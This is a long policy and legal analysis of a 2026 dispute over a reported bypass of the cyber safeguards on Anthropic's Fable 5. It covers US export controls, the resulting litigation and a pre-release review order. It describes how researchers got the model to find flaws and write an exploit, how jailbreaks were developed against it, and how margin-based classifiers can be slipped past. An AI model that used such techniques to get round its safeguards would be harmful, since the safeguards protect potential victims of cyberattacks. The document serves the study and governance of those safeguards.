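Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

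Several outsiders agreed, including Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After Anthropic showed her Amazon's report, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion to the report. She also signed the open letter, which argued that other models can do the same work. Her opinion carries some weight because she read the report, but repeating the tests would be stronger evidence. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government had run its own tests, but didn't give the results.

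The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether Anthropic refused to withdraw or fix Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't claim that it offered to withdraw Fable 5, and its officials spent Friday arguing that the bypass was simple and not a flaw in the safeguards. Bove, citing Politico, says Amodei resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. The charge that he refused to fix it is weaker, because nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, and Anthropic did train one over the following two weeks.

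Anthropic and US officials disagreed mainly about what to measure. Anthropic compared what the model had produced with what other models produce, while officials worried about the abilities that its safeguards were meant to block. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it is not very reassuring that GPT-5.5 can find the same few flaws, because Fable 5, unlike GPT-5.5, has Mythos-level abilities to unlock. The question is then whether a bypass that unlocks a minor ability makes it more likely that someone can unlock the dangerous ones.

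*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this suspicion in the talks about the bypass. If the report is right, testing the bypass could not have fully resolved the government's concerns. Sacks denied that Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Department of War played any part.

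### The safety margin

Whether a small bypass leads to a large one depends on how the classifiers work. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and that truly harmful requests score above 60. If it blocks only requests above 60, an attacker who can disguise a request well enough to lower its score by a few points may get through. If it blocks everything above 30, the requests between 30 and 60 form the margin. A trick that takes 15 points off every score would then let through some requests from the bottom of the margin, but a request for an attack tool that would have scored 80 would score 65 and still be blocked. However, honest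 users whose requests fall in the margin would also be refused.

Anthropic distinguishes three degrees of failure. A minor jailbreak reaches only the margin, or slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The company classes every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

The demonstration code makes that less clear. Anthropic published a more detailed description of its safeguards just after Fable 5 returned, sorting cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It classes finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk and writing exploits as high-risk, and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write at least one exploit. Anthropic's tests on weaker models suggest that this gave attackers nothing new, but they don't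 show that the classifiers were working as intended.

There was also evidence before the launch that skilled attackers could get past the model's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, which reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, UK AISI had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic says that no tester found a universal jailbreak. It also said at launch that some jailbreaks would be found and that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer. It was relying on several layers of protection, including monitoring and retaining customer data for 30 days, to catch what the classifiers missed.

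The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. It is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop other techniques, or a determined attacker who changes this one. The extra refusals of harmless coding requests widened the safety margin.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration. The fix therefore mostly changes which model answers and adds little security, unless those tests are wrong, in which case the bypass was more serious than Anthropic says. Either way, the fix seems unlikely to have satisfied someone who thought the answers themselves were dangerous. It makes more sense as a way to show that Anthropic could close a hole in Fable 5's safeguards on request.

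The public knows CAISI's opinion only secondhand. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that the company had to make more. These accounts can both be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one weakness that an agency wants fixed. But by mid-June officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders cannot check either account against CAISI's results.

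### The conditions of return

The government obtained three commitments from Anthropic as well as a better classifier. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which cites Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity to the government.

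In its own announcement, Anthropic made more specific promises. It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and its engineers would help the testers. It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and notify officials of them, and it would show officials its reports on hostile users before publishing them. It would also provide computing power for government testing and have a team watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

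Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic could therefore lose the licence exemption even if it kept every commitment. Neither the published conditions nor the reporting on the letter specifies how serious a bypass would have to be to bring the controls back. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear which technical or policy changes had satisfied the Commerce Department.

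Anthropic has to look for security problems and report malicious activity to an agency that can shut its product down, without knowing what would lead the agency to do so. A cautious company might over-report to protect itself, but one preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, might prefer to describe a borderline finding as minor.

### Scoring the bypass

As a partial remedy, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks used for hacking, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below.

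*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. They may raise the final level if they think the sum understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, it scores 0 on the capability gain criterion, the scoring stops, and the finding is CJS-0.

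The table applies the draft to the bypass in Amazon's report. The scores are estimates, not figures published by Anthropic, and they assume that all four criteria run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

| Criterion | What it measures | Estimated score | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 | Anthropic's own tests on weaker models |
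| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | 1: several flaws, but apparently one kind of task | Anthropic's description of Amazon's report |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | 3: no special skill with AI models, though most of the attack is still to be built | Anthropic's description and Moussouris's reading |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 4: an ordinary request that many people might try | Anthropic's description and Moussouris's reading |

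On these estimates the bypass is CJS-0, because a score of 0 for capability gain ends the calculation. The other three scores show how much the rating depends on that one. If the government's testers had found even a small capability gain and scored it 1, the total would be 1 + 1 + 3 + 4 = 9 out of 16, which would move the bypass from informational to somewhere in the middle of the scale. The simplicity that Anthropic cited in its defence would then count against the company, since a technique that anyone can use is worse than one that takes months to develop.

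So the result depends on one score, and Anthropic, the company with the most at stake, ran the tests behind it. That doesn't make the tests wrong, since Anthropic named the models it used, several of them belong to other developers, and over 100 security experts supported the general claim. Anyone with Amazon's report, including CAISI and the NSA, could repeat the comparison in a few days. Publishing a different answer would have greatly strengthened the government's case.

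The criterion is also open to objection. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but today the same behaviour scores 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. This scoring makes sense for a single flaw, but when it is applied to whole models, the standard loosens whenever any developer releases a stronger one. A jailbreak could score 0 because a rival's model has the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, which does not justify a more lenient score.

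CNAS proposed four different criteria while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the released content is, and abilities that are already available score low. "Depth", which has no close equivalent in Anthropic's draft, measures whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, through a long task that the model carries out on its own. Measuring this would help with the government's worry about what else a bypass might reach, because a technique that works throughout a long task is a more useful starting point for an attacker. Anthropic's published account doesn't cover the depth of Amazon's technique.

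### Acting without an agreed measure

In June each side used a standard that would have supported its conclusion almost regardless of the details of the bypass. The government treated any bypass of a Mythos-class model as grave, which would let it recall every such model at any time, since no developer can rule out bypasses. Under Anthropic's standard, a bypass matters only if it allows more than other models can already do, so a developer could use its own tests to dismiss most bypasses. Without a common standard, Anthropic's comparison with other models could not change the officials' minds, and the officials gave Anthropic no result that it would have had to accept.

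There is still a good argument for shutting the model down first and investigating later, because a late shutdown can't take back what the model has already written. Anthropic had also said that Mythos-level abilities were too dangerous for the public. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no jailbreak but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. A voluntary pause of a few days would have harmed the company much less than what followed.

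That argument justifies the first few days of the shutdown much better than the following two weeks. The central factual question was whether weaker models could do the same things, which testers could check quickly. Yet on 26 June, two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity of the bypass as contested. Meanwhile, the models that Anthropic said could do the same work stayed on sale, while security teams lost access to Fable 5 and, until 26 June, Mythos 5. If Anthropic's tests were right, the shutdown did almost nothing to keep the reported ability from attackers, and if they were wrong, the government had a strong reason to say so and to examine the other models.

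The lack of a measure of severity also made the response cruder. CNAS lists several steps between doing nothing and a shutdown, such as patching the one technique, correcting the safeguards more widely or limiting access to users with verified identities. Officials can choose among these only if they can say how serious the problem is. In its order of 12 June, the government went straight to the strongest step. It took a milder one only on 26 June, when it approved a list of users for Mythos 5.

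A shared scale would have given both sides the same question to test. Officials still could not have used it to find out whether a China-linked group had used Mythos, and it could not have repaired the mistrust over Anthropic's growing list of partners.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, took the idea further by publishing a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on four similar criteria and treats capability gain as the most important. A jailbreak gets 0 for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, and 3 if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. The June bypass would score 0 by Anthropic's account and close to 3 by Sacks's. The Forum invited comments until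 21 December and advised against relying on the draft before then. The framework would rate jailbreaks of the founders' own models, and the Commerce Department has not said that it would use the scale before sending another letter.

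## Does export law reach the use of a model over the internet?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June used export law to stop foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although customers never receive a copy of either model. US export law clearly applies when a company sends a model's weights abroad. It is doubtful whether it also applies when a developer in Toronto asks the model a question over the internet, and no court is known to have ruled on this.

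### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute on exports of dual-use items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

BIS usually controls an item by adding it to the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code and a technical description, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends largely on the code and the destination. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications along with BIS. Every company that makes the same item faces the same rule and can look it up before selling.

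Other controls depend on who will use an item and for what. An exporter may need a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows the item will go to a hostile military's intelligence service. If the exporter doesn't know, BIS can tell it in an "is informed" letter like the one Lutnick sent. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letters don't need formal approval from the other three departments, S&P Global reported.

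Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company also exports technology or source code when it releases it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. If a laboratory in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to India. The rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

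Lutnick's letter covered exports, deemed exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. According to the text News Times reprinted, it applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Read literally, that includes an American who uses the model from Paris, if using it counts as exporting it.

### The two provisions behind the letter

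To defend the letter in court, Commerce would have to show that the models are items its rules cover, that letting a foreigner use one is an export, and that the law allows a licence requirement this broad. Even if using a model is an export, each of the two provisions Lutnick cited has a problem with breadth or procedure.

The first, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, deals with military intelligence. It applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and other countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" of any item under its rules if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence service of one of these countries, or that someone there will put it to a "military-intelligence end use". BIS defines that use narrowly, as work on weapons and certain other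 military items in support of such a service.

Russian military intelligence would plainly want a model that finds software flaws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record gives this risk a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement based on it unprecedented. The government's best answer is that § 744.22 also covers diversion. A Russian officer could open an account through a front company in Singapore, so a requirement limited to the named countries would be easy to get around. But anyone can pass on almost any online service, so this reasoning has no obvious limit and would extend a power over specific exports to all exports.

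BIS reviews licence applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so if Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve a British bank, it would probably have been refused. Lutnick avoided this on 26 June by lifting the licence requirement for the organisations on his list instead of granting them licences. His second letter still described their use of Mythos 5 as exports and deemed exports, according to the wording Axios published.

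The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the 2018 Act and concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits a new kind of AI model better because it isn't tied to particular countries. It also expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress foresaw that Commerce would use letters for new technology.

But Congress gave Commerce this power over technology that the government has already identified through a set process. The president leads that process with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, according to *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, CustomsMobile's copy of the statute. The process includes a public comment period, and officials must consider whether controls would limit the technology's spread. For Fable 5, that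 would have meant comparing it with the other models that Anthropic said could do the same work.

On 18 June, two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether his department had followed this process and, if not, what entitled it to skip the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Since no interagency review preceded the order, officials probably did not run the process for these two models. Commerce could argue that an earlier review covered frontier AI, or that it may impose an interim control before completing the process. If the second argument is right, Commerce can put off public comment for as long as it calls a control interim.

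### Three possible exports

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three theories of what Commerce might be controlling: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, or any access to the running model. Who needs a licence depends heavily on which theory applies. The table applies each theory to typical cases, assuming the model runs on servers in the United States.

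| Person | If the weights are the export | If dangerous answers are the export | If access is the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer on a US work visa who handles the weights | Licence needed | Only for answers with controlled content | Licence needed |
| Foreign student using Fable 5 in California | No licence | Only for answers with controlled content | Licence needed |
| Canadian developer using Fable 5 in Toronto | No licence | Only for answers with controlled content | Licence needed |
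| American using Fable 5 in Paris | No licence | Only for answers with controlled content | Licence needed, on the letter's wording |
| Permanent US resident using Fable 5 in California | No licence | No licence | No licence |

### The weights

The Commerce Department's legal case for control is strongest for model weights, because they are a distinct item that a company can copy and send. Sending them to a data centre in Ireland would be an ordinary export, and giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export.

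In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list for the first time. The rule left out weights that their developer had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown calls the government's position a "non-enforcement policy". Lutnick did not base his order on the rule.

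Commerce could control weights even without a working list entry, because § 744.22 applies to any item under the export rules, listed or not. But a control on weights would have missed almost everyone the letter was aimed at. It would instead have affected Anthropic's own foreign staff, including, as Rozenshtein notes, some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. He argues that over time it would also make it hard for American laboratories to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

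A developer could also argue that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover model weights. The rule covers technology and source code, the instructions a programmer writes, but not object code, the version a computer runs. Weights are arguably closer to object code, because they are numbers that a computer uses and a person can't read. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. That seems the better view, since someone with the weights can retrain the model as well as run it. But Commerce would then have to show that the weights meet its own definition of technology, which is information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the June letter named no such item.

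### The answers

A model's answer is easier to treat as an export than the model itself, because the answer is sent to the customer. Suppose a user in Brazil gets Fable 5 to write detailed instructions for building an intrusion tool that is on the control list. Those instructions are arguably information necessary to develop a controlled item, and Anthropic has sent them abroad. On this theory, Anthropic would need a licence for that answer but not for a translated contract or a sales forecast.

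This fits the government's stated worry quite well. Mayer Brown suggests a narrow reading of the letter along these lines, with BIS targeting the models' offensive output rather than claiming power over AI models in general. But Lutnick put the licence requirement on the two models by name. According to Harvard Law Review, he identified neither the kinds of answer that concerned him nor the controlled items they would help to build. He also restricted answers that did not exist yet, most of which would have been harmless.

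Commerce has to argue that a ban on all foreign use is a precaution against dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thinks this argument depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. If they reliably stop the dangerous answers, the argument doesn't justify a blanket ban. If they don't, the ban is easier to defend, though a narrower order to block certain requests from foreign users might have been enough. The legal question therefore depends on the dispute over the bypass, which neither side settled in public.

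Under this theory, Anthropic could also have served any American in the United States without a licence, whatever they asked for, because giving attack code to an American criminal there is not an export. Export law is meant to deal with foreign countries and people, so it is a poor substitute for safeguards against misuse.

### Access to the running model

Lutnick's letter makes most sense if letting a foreigner use the model is the export. This is the only one of the three theories that explains why a Canadian programmer needed a licence to ask the model for help with a website. The theory would also affect companies that don't think of themselves as exporters. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses to check their internal tools and automated agents, which might send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model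 that the employee didn't choose.

For someone inside the United States, whether export law reaches the use of a model depends on the word "release". BIS defines it in *§ 734.15* (copied on CustomsMobile) as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of either. A person using Fable 5 sees its answers, but not its weights, design or source code. When BIS revised these definitions in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling a chat with the model a release would be "a considerable stretch".

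BIS also requires permission for using "access information", such as a password, to release technology to a foreigner. That may be the closest the rules come to covering an online account. But a password for Fable 5 only lets the user put questions to it, unlike a password to a folder of chip designs, which lets the user read the designs.

When the user is abroad, Commerce doesn't need to show that a release occurred, because it could rely on the simpler definition of an export as a transmission out of the United States. But Anthropic transmits only the model's answer, so Commerce would again have to argue about what particular answers contain.

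BIS's own past advice is a further obstacle. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026 and that companies have widely relied on them. BIS can change its position, but a cloud company that had followed this advice for up to 17 years could fairly complain about learning of the change from a private letter to a different company.

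Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export rules are hard to apply to the use of a model over the internet because officials wrote them for separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. A model that anyone can call at any time doesn't fit that pattern well.

### If answers can be used to copy a model

Commerce could reply that people with access to a model can reproduce some of its abilities without copying its weights. They do this through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of requests and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models, so the company would find it awkward to deny the danger.

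The most serious argument for treating access as a transfer is that users could distill the model by training another one on its answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of what makes a model dangerous, it may not matter much to national security that the weights never moved. But BIS has treated a similar problem differently. A company may give object code to a foreigner in the United States without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

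The comparison is imperfect because distillation at scale may be easier than reverse engineering, and the result may be worth far more. The object-code rule also helps only with foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad can still be an export. But even if a court accepted it, the distillation argument would justify restricting customers who send huge numbers of requests or appear to be training a rival model, not the requirement that a lawyer in Toronto needed a licence to draft one letter.

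### Software that everyone can already get

Harvard Law Review describes a "plausible out" for Anthropic in § 734.7 of the regulations, which excludes widely disseminated software from the export rules. The exclusion would help Anthropic much more with Fable 5, which was on general sale, than with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

The exception works best against the theory that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. If Commerce says that Anthropic sends Fable 5 to everyone who uses it, Anthropic can answer that it has sent Fable 5 to the general public, which resembles wide dissemination. If Commerce says that customers never receive the software, the exception doesn't apply, but it becomes hard to say what the customers were exporting or receiving. A court might resolve this problem by holding that software is disseminated only when people can obtain and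 pass on a copy, which would make the exception available to open-weight models but not to Fable 5.

That result would be strange as security policy. A developer could take a model outside the export rules by publishing its weights, which is irreversible, while a developer that kept control of the weights could need a licence for every foreign user.

### Speech, and the limit in sanctions law

Both § 734.7 and a similar exception in sanctions law protect the free flow of information, which is also a First Amendment concern. The sanctions exception comes from Congress, in the Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, but the amendment bars him from using it to control "informational materials", such as publications and films. The 2018 export statute has no such limit.

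The first company to challenge Lutnick's letter in court argued, among other things, that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. That could be a good argument against a sanctions order, but it seems weak against the letter, because Lutnick cited the 2018 Act and the amendment doesn't apply to that Act.

The First Amendment applies whichever statute the government uses. Hoefer reads the encryption disputes of the 1990s as having settled that the government can control code even when it has no physical form. But Lutnick's order cut off essays, legal drafts and medical explanations as well as code that could damage a computer, and a judge would probably ask why the government couldn't have restricted only exploits. It is harder to predict how a court would treat the model's answers, since it would have to decide whose speech they are, or whether the interest of Americans and their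 foreign colleagues in reading them is enough to protect them.

The government might have avoided some of these problems by using sanctions law, but would have faced others. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions officials don't have to show that a service releases technology. But they must comply with the Berman Amendment, and they have no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review also considers a 2019 emergency order on foreign threats to American communications technology and finds it a poor fit, because the president designed it to control imports.

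### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and they lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic shut it off. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction against its enforcement, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic, which was negotiating with the Commerce Department at the time, did not join the case. On the day Legion sued, Anthropic repeated that it was grateful to the administration.

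MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises Legion's complaint, which claims a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that the order exceeds both the 2018 export statute and the emergency powers act. Legion had good reason to attack the government's authority directly, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. Showing that Lutnick acted hastily or gave poor reasons may therefore not be enough. Legion has to persuade a judge that he exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution.

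Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case has been reported since. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, because a ruling would change nothing for the parties. They sometimes make an exception if the government could issue a similar order again and it would end too soon for a judge to review. Legion could point out that these controls lasted 18 days and that Lutnick reserved the right to bring them back. Kessler also told Congress in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers don't cooperate. But Legion would have to show that a new order was reasonably likely to affect Legion itself.

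The company's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg that he sued because the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). If the court dismisses the case because the order is no longer in effect, the government could still do this. A developer that receives a similar letter will have to decide whether to obey while its lawyers argue, and it may risk criminal penalties if it waits for an answer before complying.

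### The bill in Congress

Congress had begun to deal with remote access before the June order, mainly because of chips. Chinese companies that can't buy the most advanced American AI chips may still be able to rent them through a cloud service. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control such access as it controls exports. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) stated at the time that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

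Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacks this power today, since the House was unlikely to vote to grant a power that BIS already had. The evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes this one as clarifying BIS's authority. A court would give more weight to the text of the 2018 Act and to what BIS has told companies since 2009.

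The bill is not known to have become law. FDD Action, which supports it, was still urging the Senate to act on 25 June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls five days later, and no Senate vote has been reported since.

If the Senate acts, the version it chooses will matter for AI models. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the House bill covers a foreign person's access over a network to any item under US jurisdiction if using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A frontier model could well meet that description. The Senate version, which Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, covers access through cloud infrastructure, a term IAPS thinks the bill defines too narrowly. The bill might cover a customer who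 rents chips to run a model but not one who pays Anthropic to have its model answer questions.

Commerce could address part of the problem without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS describe the models that concern it in technical terms and publish a temporary entry on the control list, in a category it keeps for items it has not yet classified. Developers could then check a new model against the entry before launch. But a list entry only identifies the item, so BIS would still need a legal basis for treating a customer's question to a model as an export.

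## How does the US pre-release review work, and is it voluntary?

Executive Order 14409 lets a developer show the government a powerful model before releasing it and sets no penalty for declining. President Trump signed the order ten days before the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. Later in June, before the rules for this review were ready, officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and described its cooperation as voluntary. But Fable 5 was still offline, so OpenAI could see what the government might do to a developer that resisted.

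### What section 3 provides

The review comes from section 3 of the order. According to the text in the Federal Register, three departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA). The Commerce Department, where CAISI tests models, has only a consulting role.

The agencies start with a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA but doesn't need their agreement. Read strictly, the phrase means the threshold, though critics of the order take it to include the decision on each model.

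A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from the day the first outside partners get the model, although some press accounts describe the period as 30 days before public release. A developer that planned to give partners a model on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September. Section 3 sets no minimum or maximum time between release to partners and release to the public.

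The developer and the government also choose the partners together, to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, none of which were among the named launch partners for Mythos Preview.

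The benchmark measures only what a model can do. If two models are equally good at hacking and only one has strong classifiers, both are covered. Section 3 doesn't set a pass mark for safeguards or list the possible outcomes of a review. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might finish the 30 days without learning how its model scored.

Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A standard clause later in the order states that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. A developer therefore could not sue the government on the basis of the order alone if its review ran to 45 days or its preferred partner was turned down.

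### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed the government up to 90 days for its review. President Trump was due to sign a draft in May but pulled it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had floated vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", which the agency must approve before it can be sold. The signed order does not require government approval before release.

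The shorter period matters because developers now release models quickly. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 69 days later. With a 90-day review before each partner release, officials could still have been testing one model when its successor was ready. Thirty days gives testers less time to find weaknesses, but UK AISI needed only hours to develop its first jailbreak of Fable 5. A longer review would help more with slow work, such as testing whether a model can carry out a long attack against a defended network.

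### GPT-5.6 and the first request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A source told Axios that this cooperation began before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect to need government approval for each customer.

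On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the model would go to a small group of partners first at the government's request, The Information reported. He also spoke that day to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. This account of the conversation comes from an unnamed source, as does the report that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

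So the two offices that asked for limits were not the ones section 3 put in charge of the review. A third body, the Commerce Department, had issued the export order against Anthropic. Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that AI companies were confused about which agency was directing policy.

Axios' source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below its Critical threshold. Officials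 compared the model with Mythos, while OpenAI compared it with its own standard. The two sides in the dispute over Fable 5 had also measured different things.

The limits also applied to the two weaker versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI designed Luna to be fast and cheap. If the classified threshold had existed, testers could have checked each version against it, and Luna might have gone on general sale immediately.

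About 20 companies got the preview on 26 June. Axios reported that the government had approved them, but OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials just received a list. In a memo to staff that The Information obtained and Gold cites, Altman said the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably the more reliable account, since he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees, though the public knows it only through press reports.

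OpenAI complied but said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners who need them. It accepted the limits because it saw them as the best way to get to a wider release within weeks.

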